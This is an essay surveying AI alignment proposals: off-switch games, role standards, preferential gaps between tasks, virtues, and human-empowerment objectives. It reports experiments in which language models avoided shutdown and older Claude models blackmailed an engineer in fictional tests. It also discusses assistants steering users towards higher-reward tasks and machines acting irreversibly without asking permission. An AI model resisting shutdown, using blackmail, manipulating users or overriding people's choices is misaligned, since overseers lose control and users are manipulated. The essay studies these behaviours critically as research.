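Russell and his colleagues wanted machines to learn people's preferences because the right reward function is so hard to write down. Neth's most important point is that if answers can mislead, whether Rob obeys Alice depends on Rob's starting probabilities, which are presumably just as hard to get right. The comparison is a little unfair to learning, since evidence can correct a bad starting probability but not a fixed reward. However, the correction may come too late. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky orange. A machine confident enough in the plan would carry it out without asking, and nobody could reverse the result.

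Misleading answers and bad starting probabilities are problems of learning, unlike the conflict between Bob's earlier and later wishes. Neth concludes that a proof that machines will defer needs strong assumptions, which may not hold for real machines, because weaker assumptions prove little. This is a good argument against a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often machines would refuse to defer. The proof also assumes that the machine is already trying to serve a person's preferences, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting a machine to do that as a difficult open problem.

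In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is less worried about machines that resist being switched off. Thorstad compares them to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner asks. Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

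The experiment suggests that developers can often get a model to accept shutdown by giving it clear instructions, without making it uncertain about what people want. But shutdown only stopped the models from finishing maths problems. The experiment also doesn't test Russell's proposal, because the models weren't built to play an assistance game.

A machine that had learned everything might still ask permission if it had learned that people like to be asked. The off-switch models leave this out because in them an action is worth the same to the person with or without permission. Suppose the attic robot knows that clearing the attic is worth 10 to the man, that not being asked would bother him enough to reduce that value by 3, and that he would refuse by mistake 10% of the time. Asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and acting at once is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the robot asks. If clearing the attic were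 worth 100, asking would be worth 90 and acting at once 97, so the robot would act without asking.

Better learning would not change this, because the robot already knows everything about the man. It maximises a single total in which his wish to be asked is only one item, so the more valuable it thinks a plan is, the less his permission matters.

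## What could guide a machine other than a utility function?

The attic robot could overrule the man even when it knew everything about him, because it maximised a single total. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to guide a machine without giving it a total to maximise. Others would keep an objective but choose one that doesn't depend on what any particular person wants.

### The standards of a role

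Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a machine should follow the standards of its social role, so a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. They say a good assistant pays attention to the values behind a request and lets those values change without manipulating them. It doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one part of life applies to another. If a user wants to hurt somebody in anger, it may try to dissuade them, and it can refuse to carry out the harm.

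Suppose Maya asks for help choosing between law and music. A machine built to satisfy her preferences needs a ranking of the two careers, and may push her towards the one it ranks higher. A good assistant would find out what each job pays, suggest that she talk to some musicians, and take no view on which life is better.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already guide chatbots partly by a standard, though they don't describe it that way. When developers pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, they usually ask which answer follows the instructions better or is less harmful, not which one those people personally prefer, so the comparisons are evidence about that standard.

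An assistant also affects people other than its user, and utility theory has its own way of taking them into account. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the machine's do too, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem also assumes that they all have the same beliefs, and it doesn't supply the weights. Suppose Ann's utility is 1 if a machine drills tonight and 0 if it doesn't, and Bill's is the reverse. With equal weights, the machine is indifferent. If we keep the weights equal but multiply Ann's utilities by ten, which represents her preferences just as well, the machine drills. Somebody has to justify a comparison between Ann's utilities and Bill's on grounds other than the axioms.

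Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have machines follow standards negotiated by the people affected. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers favours the copying, but a negotiated standard might give authors a veto. People who will never agree on how to rank every outcome may still agree on a few rules, and a company doesn't have to be benevolent to accept rules that also benefit it.

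Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people can't agree, machines should follow standards those people would have agreed to. Groups could also run separate systems if those systems hardly affect outsiders. Working out a hypothetical agreement takes time, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes quicker approximations. For example, a pharmacy robot could serve people in order unless somebody arrives struggling to breathe, and only then think about what the whole queue would accept.

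The most serious objection is that people can agree on something bad. *Position* (2026) argues that if the parties to a negotiation have bad enough values, the procedure may endorse those values. It proposes a non-negotiable minimum standard, and accepts that this would exclude a vast array of people's actual preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a fair agreement is one that nobody affected could reasonably reject. But somebody then has to judge which rejections are reasonable, so their proposal also depends on a judgement from outside the negotiation.

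### Preferences that stop at the edge of a task

Even if the standards for each task are right, a general assistant has to move between tasks. A reward function may be good enough within one task, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. That does not by itself justify giving the assistant a reward function for each task and having it maximise the sum.

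Suppose the assistant can earn at most 4 an hour for checking contracts and 10 an hour for writing birthday poems. A user has two hours of contracts to check:

| | First hour | Second hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant checks contracts throughout | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| It takes time from the first hour to talk the user into poems | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Adding the rewards from different tasks together gives the assistant an incentive to favour some tasks over others, even if it behaves perfectly within each one. It gets more total reward by steering the user away from the job they came with.

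Existing models favour some tasks over others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested twenty models from ten companies by having them choose tasks that they then had to perform. All twenty had similar preferences, and they chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This makes it reasonable to worry about models steering users, although a model that picks the task it likes from a menu may never try to change a user's mind.

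Scaling the rewards so that the best possible result is worth 10 in every task isn't enough, because any small difference in the reward the assistant can actually get gives it a reason to prefer one task over another. If a smudged contract can earn only 9, the assistant again has a reason to suggest poems.

A preferential gap doesn't have this weakness. Thornley proposed using gaps to get machines to accept being switched off. His agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, so it has no preference about when its history ends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend this to tasks. Their machine ranks any two histories that have the same schedule of tasks, but has a gap between histories with different schedules. It prefers two hours of contracts done well, worth 8, to the same two hours done badly. It has no preference between the contracts done well and the history with poems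 worth 13, and would still have none if the 13 were raised to 14.

A machine without a preference might still steer users arbitrarily. Thornley answers that an agent shouldn't give anything up to shift the chances between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Talking about poems lowers quality by a point in the first hour, whether or not the user is persuaded. If the user sticks to contracts, the total is 7 instead of 8. If the user switches, it is 13 instead of the 14 an unprompted switch would have given. Steering gives a worse result in both cases, so the machine leaves the user alone.

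Thornley and colleagues also suggest training for such gaps by rewarding a machine less when it repeats a choice. In a simplified version, a machine plays two rounds without being able to tell which one it is in. It gets 1 for a good run of either length, but only 0.5 in the second round if it repeats the length it chose in the first. Always choosing long runs gets a total of 1.5, while tossing a coin each time gets 1.75 on average, so training encourages the machine to favour neither length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this method may not work for switching between tasks, and that nobody yet knows how to engineer the gaps at scale. They add that many systems don't need them. For example, a route planner that stops when it finds a route doesn't represent the conversation it is used in, or the possibility of changing the subject.

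John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a machine with gaps in its preferences will tend to close them by making commitments. Suppose half of an assistant's users bring a smudged contract, worth at most 4, and the assistant could steer them to a poem worth 10. The other half want a poem in a language the assistant barely knows, also worth at most 4, and it could steer them to a clean contract worth 10. The assistant has an even chance of each task whether it leaves everyone alone or commits in advance to steering everyone. It earns at most 4 if it leaves them alone and 10 if it steers them, so it can prefer the commitment without comparing a poem with a contract.

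Petersen proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid sure losses, but that doesn't answer this, because here the machine is pursuing a gain. A better answer is that the machine would have to commit before it knew which user it had. If it starts planning only after the user has spoken, the gap protects that user. But developers train a system on its average results over many users, so training could build in the commitment even if the machine never plans that far ahead.

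### Doing mathematics mathematically

The machines with gaps still maximise something within each task. Peli Grietzer, in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), argues that rational people don't have goals at all, and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. On this view, people act rationally by fitting their actions to practices such as mathematics, friendship and art.

Grietzer's main example is a research mathematician, and it relies on Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many qualities that mathematics can have, including elegance, rigour and clear exposition, and observes that work with one of them tends to lead to work with the others. A mathematician choosing between two problems can't add up these qualities in advance. She relies on a trained sense that one is "on to something", and doing good work on it improves that sense. Grietzer's slogan for this is "promote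 x x-ingly".

A practice is a network of actions, habits, standards and resources in which actions that meet the standards well usually lead to more such actions. An agent engaged in a practice tries to raise the overall quality of its actions, but only by acting well. Suppose the mathematician can write a sound paper that scores 8 and leads to two more like it, for a total of 24. She could instead fake a result, which scores 0 but wins a grant that pays for ten such papers, for a total of 80. An agent that maximised the total would fake the result. Grietzer's mathematician wouldn't, because faking a result isn't a mathematical way to promote mathematics.

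Such an agent also reflects on its values differently. If freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, someone looking for a few basic goals may conclude that freedom is only a means to health and comfort. Grietzer treats the same fact as evidence that freedom is worth valuing in itself, because freedom and other valuable things support each other. People often reason this way when they defend quantum physics by listing its applications, without thinking that the applications are all it is good for.

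Grietzer thinks it plausible that the natural boundaries of mathematics would keep a machine devoted to it from taking over the planet's computers to get more computing power, but calls the issue nuanced. One suggestion is to give the job of finding resources to a separate "support practice", as a good couples' therapist supports a relationship without being part of it. Grietzer admits that a machine with this job could harm outsiders, so wants it to treat moral virtues as practices that always apply. For example, it would promote kindness only in kind ways.

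But bad practices can have the same structure. A swindler learns from each swindle, and the proceeds pay for a subtler one. People who counted sand carefully might develop better ways of counting it. Grietzer grants that excellence isn't fully defined by its tendency to produce more excellence, just as the tendency to stay healthy doesn't distinguish a healthy tiger from a healthy human. So designers would still have to decide which practices are worth joining. Once they had, the rule against promoting a practice by bad means would exclude the faked result, which a score for total mathematical output would reward.

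### Honesty as a target

*Aligning to Virtues*, a 2026 post, also recommends virtues, mainly because of problems with the alternatives. A machine with goals for the world has a reason to gain power, which brings it into conflict with anyone who doesn't share its goals or doesn't trust it. Fixed rules are too rigid, since an action that is harmless when one machine does it might be very harmful when a million do. An obedient machine will hurt other people if its user tells it to.

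A machine that follows a rule against lying can still mislead someone with carefully chosen true statements. A machine with the virtue of honesty would check that the person had understood. It could also consider its circumstances, such as whether the same instruction had gone to one machine or to thousands.

The post predicts that virtues will be hard to train out of a machine, so developers could release a model for anyone to modify without making it easy to misuse. That resistance would be valuable if the developers had trained the right virtues, but it would also make mistaken ones hard to correct. According to the post, another drawback is that it is harder to tell whether training worked when a machine has more discretion.

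Readers of the post objected that people agree on the names of virtues but not on how to apply them. Kindness might extend to all sentient beings or only to some, and a dutiful machine could serve a terrible master. One reader asked who would want the US aviation regulator run by a machine that was honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences, when the important thing is to prevent plane crashes. Another replied that a superintelligent machine whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes.

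Both readers are partly right. A virtuous machine still has to make predictions and trade-offs, just as a conscientious regulator has to estimate how many lives a safety rule would save. But the crash-preventing machine is dangerous because it would sacrifice everything else for a single outcome, which a virtuous machine would not do.

### Values and reasons as inputs

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks machines go wrong because designers replace a value with something easier to measure. Her workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) mentions a hiring program at Amazon that was meant to find the best candidates but looked for applicants who resembled successful past employees. Most of those employees were men, so the program marked down people who had captained a women's chess club. Another program was supposed to find the sickest patients but predicted their medical costs instead.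 Black patients tended to get less care unless they were much sicker, so their costs understated their illness. The program missed more than half of the Black patients it should have picked out.

Chang's alternative is to give machines information about the values themselves. She would build many small algorithms, each for a group of situations in which the same things matter. When two options are on a par, the machine would leave the choice to a person. For example, if one job applicant is more original and another more reliable, the machine might rate them as on a par and refer the choice to the manager. The manager could commit the team to originality, and the machine could take that commitment into account the next time.

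Designers probably can't avoid substitutes altogether, because a machine can receive information about values only in some recorded form. If experts label a thousand applications as excellent or poor, a program that learns to predict the labels will learn the experts' prejudices as well as their judgement. The labels are probably a better guide to excellence than resemblance to past employees, but they are still a substitute for it. The machine also has to recognise hard choices, because if it wrongly rates one applicant as better, the manager never gets to choose between them.

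A machine might also reason explicitly about what it ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to formal methods for this, including one that works out which arguments survive when some of them attack others. Suppose a hospital's planner has three arguments:

- A: The patient can go home, because she has recovered.
- B: She hasn't recovered, because the thermometer reads 39°C.
- C: The thermometer is broken, so its reading means nothing.

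B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the planner accepts it, rejects B and accepts A. If a nurse then shows that the thermometer works, the planner has to reject C, which restores B and defeats A. The doctors can see which argument changed the result. When two arguments attack only each other, the planner can defend either one, and the method doesn't determine which to accept.

This method lets a machine change its mind for reasons, but somebody has to supply the arguments. If a sand-counter starts with the claim "more counted grains are better" and nobody attacks that claim, the method will accept it. A Humean and a follower of Parfit would disagree about whether any good argument against it exists, and the method can't settle their disagreement.

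A machine that fully responded to reasons would sometimes change its final goals. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people and other natural agents do this, so something can be an agent without somebody else setting its goals. They think fixed responses leave an agent less able to adapt and explore. Whether we would want this flexibility in a machine depends on its job. For example, a passenger would want a driverless taxi to reconsider the route but not the destination.

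### Teaching a model why

Roles, virtues and reasons are easier to describe in words than in a reward function. Developers can train language models on written accounts of how to behave and why.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test in which older Claude models faced fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. After they trained a model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should act and why.

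*Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, describes one comparison in which models began with a blackmail rate of 22%. Training on good responses reduced it to 15%, and training on the same responses with ethical deliberation included reduced it to 3%. The 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of advice about dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

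The fall from 15% to 3% is the best evidence that reasons matter, because the responses were otherwise the same. The results on advice also suggest that a model can apply what it learned to a different kind of situation. This is encouraging, because training on cases like those in the test hadn't improved behaviour in separate audits. *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that such training also makes the test less useful as a warning. In related work, Anthropic reports that teaching models the content of a written specification improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

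OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less promising results from midtraining, a stage between a model's first training on text and its later training in how to respond. Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent work, it made little difference whether the documents showed AI behaving well or badly.

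This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, whose results show only that some training carries over to some different situations. But the virtue and role proposals require training to carry over more reliably than that. A machine that is honest in the situations its developers tested but unpredictable elsewhere doesn't have the virtue of honesty, and the developers may not know where it becomes unpredictable.

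### Power to pursue any goal

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, would keep an objective but avoid having to learn what anyone wants. Their machine tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. It forms no beliefs about which of those goals people actually have. In the version they give in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a person's power, measured in bits, is:

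power = log₂ (sum over all possible goals of the chance of reaching each goal, squared)

The chances are lower for goals that take longer to reach. Squaring them gives more weight to reliable control. Someone who can guarantee either of two outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has a ½ chance of reaching each one. The squares add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, so this person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power.

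The attic robot would behave well under this objective. While the boxes are in the attic, the man can keep them or have the robot clear them out, which gives him 1 bit of power. Once they are at the dump, he can have only an empty attic, which gives him 0 bits. So the robot leaves the boxes alone and offers to clear them, without having to guess whether he treasures them. The 2025 version also gives a machine a reason to label its buttons clearly and follow the labels. It assumes that people plan for the worst thing the machine hasn't ruled out, so a commitment from the machine lets them do more.

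Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power in a way that protects the weakest. With their simplest settings, the formula is:

combined power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−power))

Two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. If one rises to 3 bits and the other falls to 1, their combined power drops to −log₂(⅛ + ½), or about 0.68. It would stay below 1 even if the stronger person's power grew without limit, so no gain for one person can make up for the other's loss. The machine therefore has little reason to concentrate power in a few people.

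The machine also takes higher-scoring actions more often, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. This is meant to limit the harm from optimising an imperfect measure too strongly. Heitzig and Potham conclude from analysing simplified situations that such objectives might be safer than ones based directly on utility. How a capable machine would behave is not yet known.

The main difficulty is that the measure counts every goal equally. A man has 3 bits of power if he can arrange his boxes in any of eight patterns, but only 1 bit if he can choose between moving near his daughter and staying near his doctor, even though the second choice is the one he would care about. The count also depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes, which was a problem for the axioms too. Heitzig and Potham hope to get a list of possible goals from what language models have learned about people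 in general. That seems sensible, but the list would then contain a judgement about which abilities are worth having.

Their machine also needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal. Armstrong and Mindermann called this a planner and proved that behaviour alone can't reveal it. Heitzig and Potham don't need to infer anyone's rewards, but they still have to make assumptions about human rationality. These assumptions matter for someone like Sherlock, the addict. If he asks the machine to lock away his drug, he is asking for fewer options, so simply counting his options would favour refusing. A machine whose model captured how the drug undermined his other plans might find that locking it away gave him more power overall.

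### Is it all utility maximisation anyway?

Heitzig and Potham's machine explicitly maximises a quantity, and if a good assistant or an honest machine behaves coherently, some utility function will fit what it does. A defender of utility functions might therefore say that none of these machines avoids them. But some utility function also fits the robot that never moves, and a function made to fit whatever a machine does can't predict what it will do next.

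The objection is more interesting if the function has to be about things we can recognise, such as the number of lies. A machine that minimised the number of lies in the world would tell one lie to stop two other people from lying, which an honest machine wouldn't do. A machine that minimised only its own lies would lie today to avoid lying twice tomorrow. To fit the honest machine, a function has to give special weight to what the machine is about to say now, so the function has to either change from moment to moment or refer to entire histories. Similarly, no function of total mathematical quality would fit the choice of the mathematician who won't fake a result.

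The assistant whose preferences have gaps between tasks is even harder to redescribe as maximizing a utility function. If the function gave poems a higher value than contracts, the assistant would steer people towards poems. If it gave them equal value, a slight improvement to either one would make the assistant prefer that one. The assistant does neither, so no function of the task and the quality of the work represents its preferences, although one could fit any single conversation.

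The defender has a stronger case when a machine has to weigh risks. Suppose a medical assistant would postpone telling a patient bad news if there were a 10% chance that the shock would cause a heart attack, but not if the chance were 1%. It is trading honesty against safety at some rate. If its rates are consistent across many cases, a utility function could summarise them, and the assistant's makers might use it to predict what the assistant will do.

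But they couldn't have written the function in advance without making the same judgements about honesty and safety. Building a second machine to maximise the summary would also be risky. If the summary was wrong about even one unusual case, that machine might seek out that case, as the railway agent did when it chose the crash.
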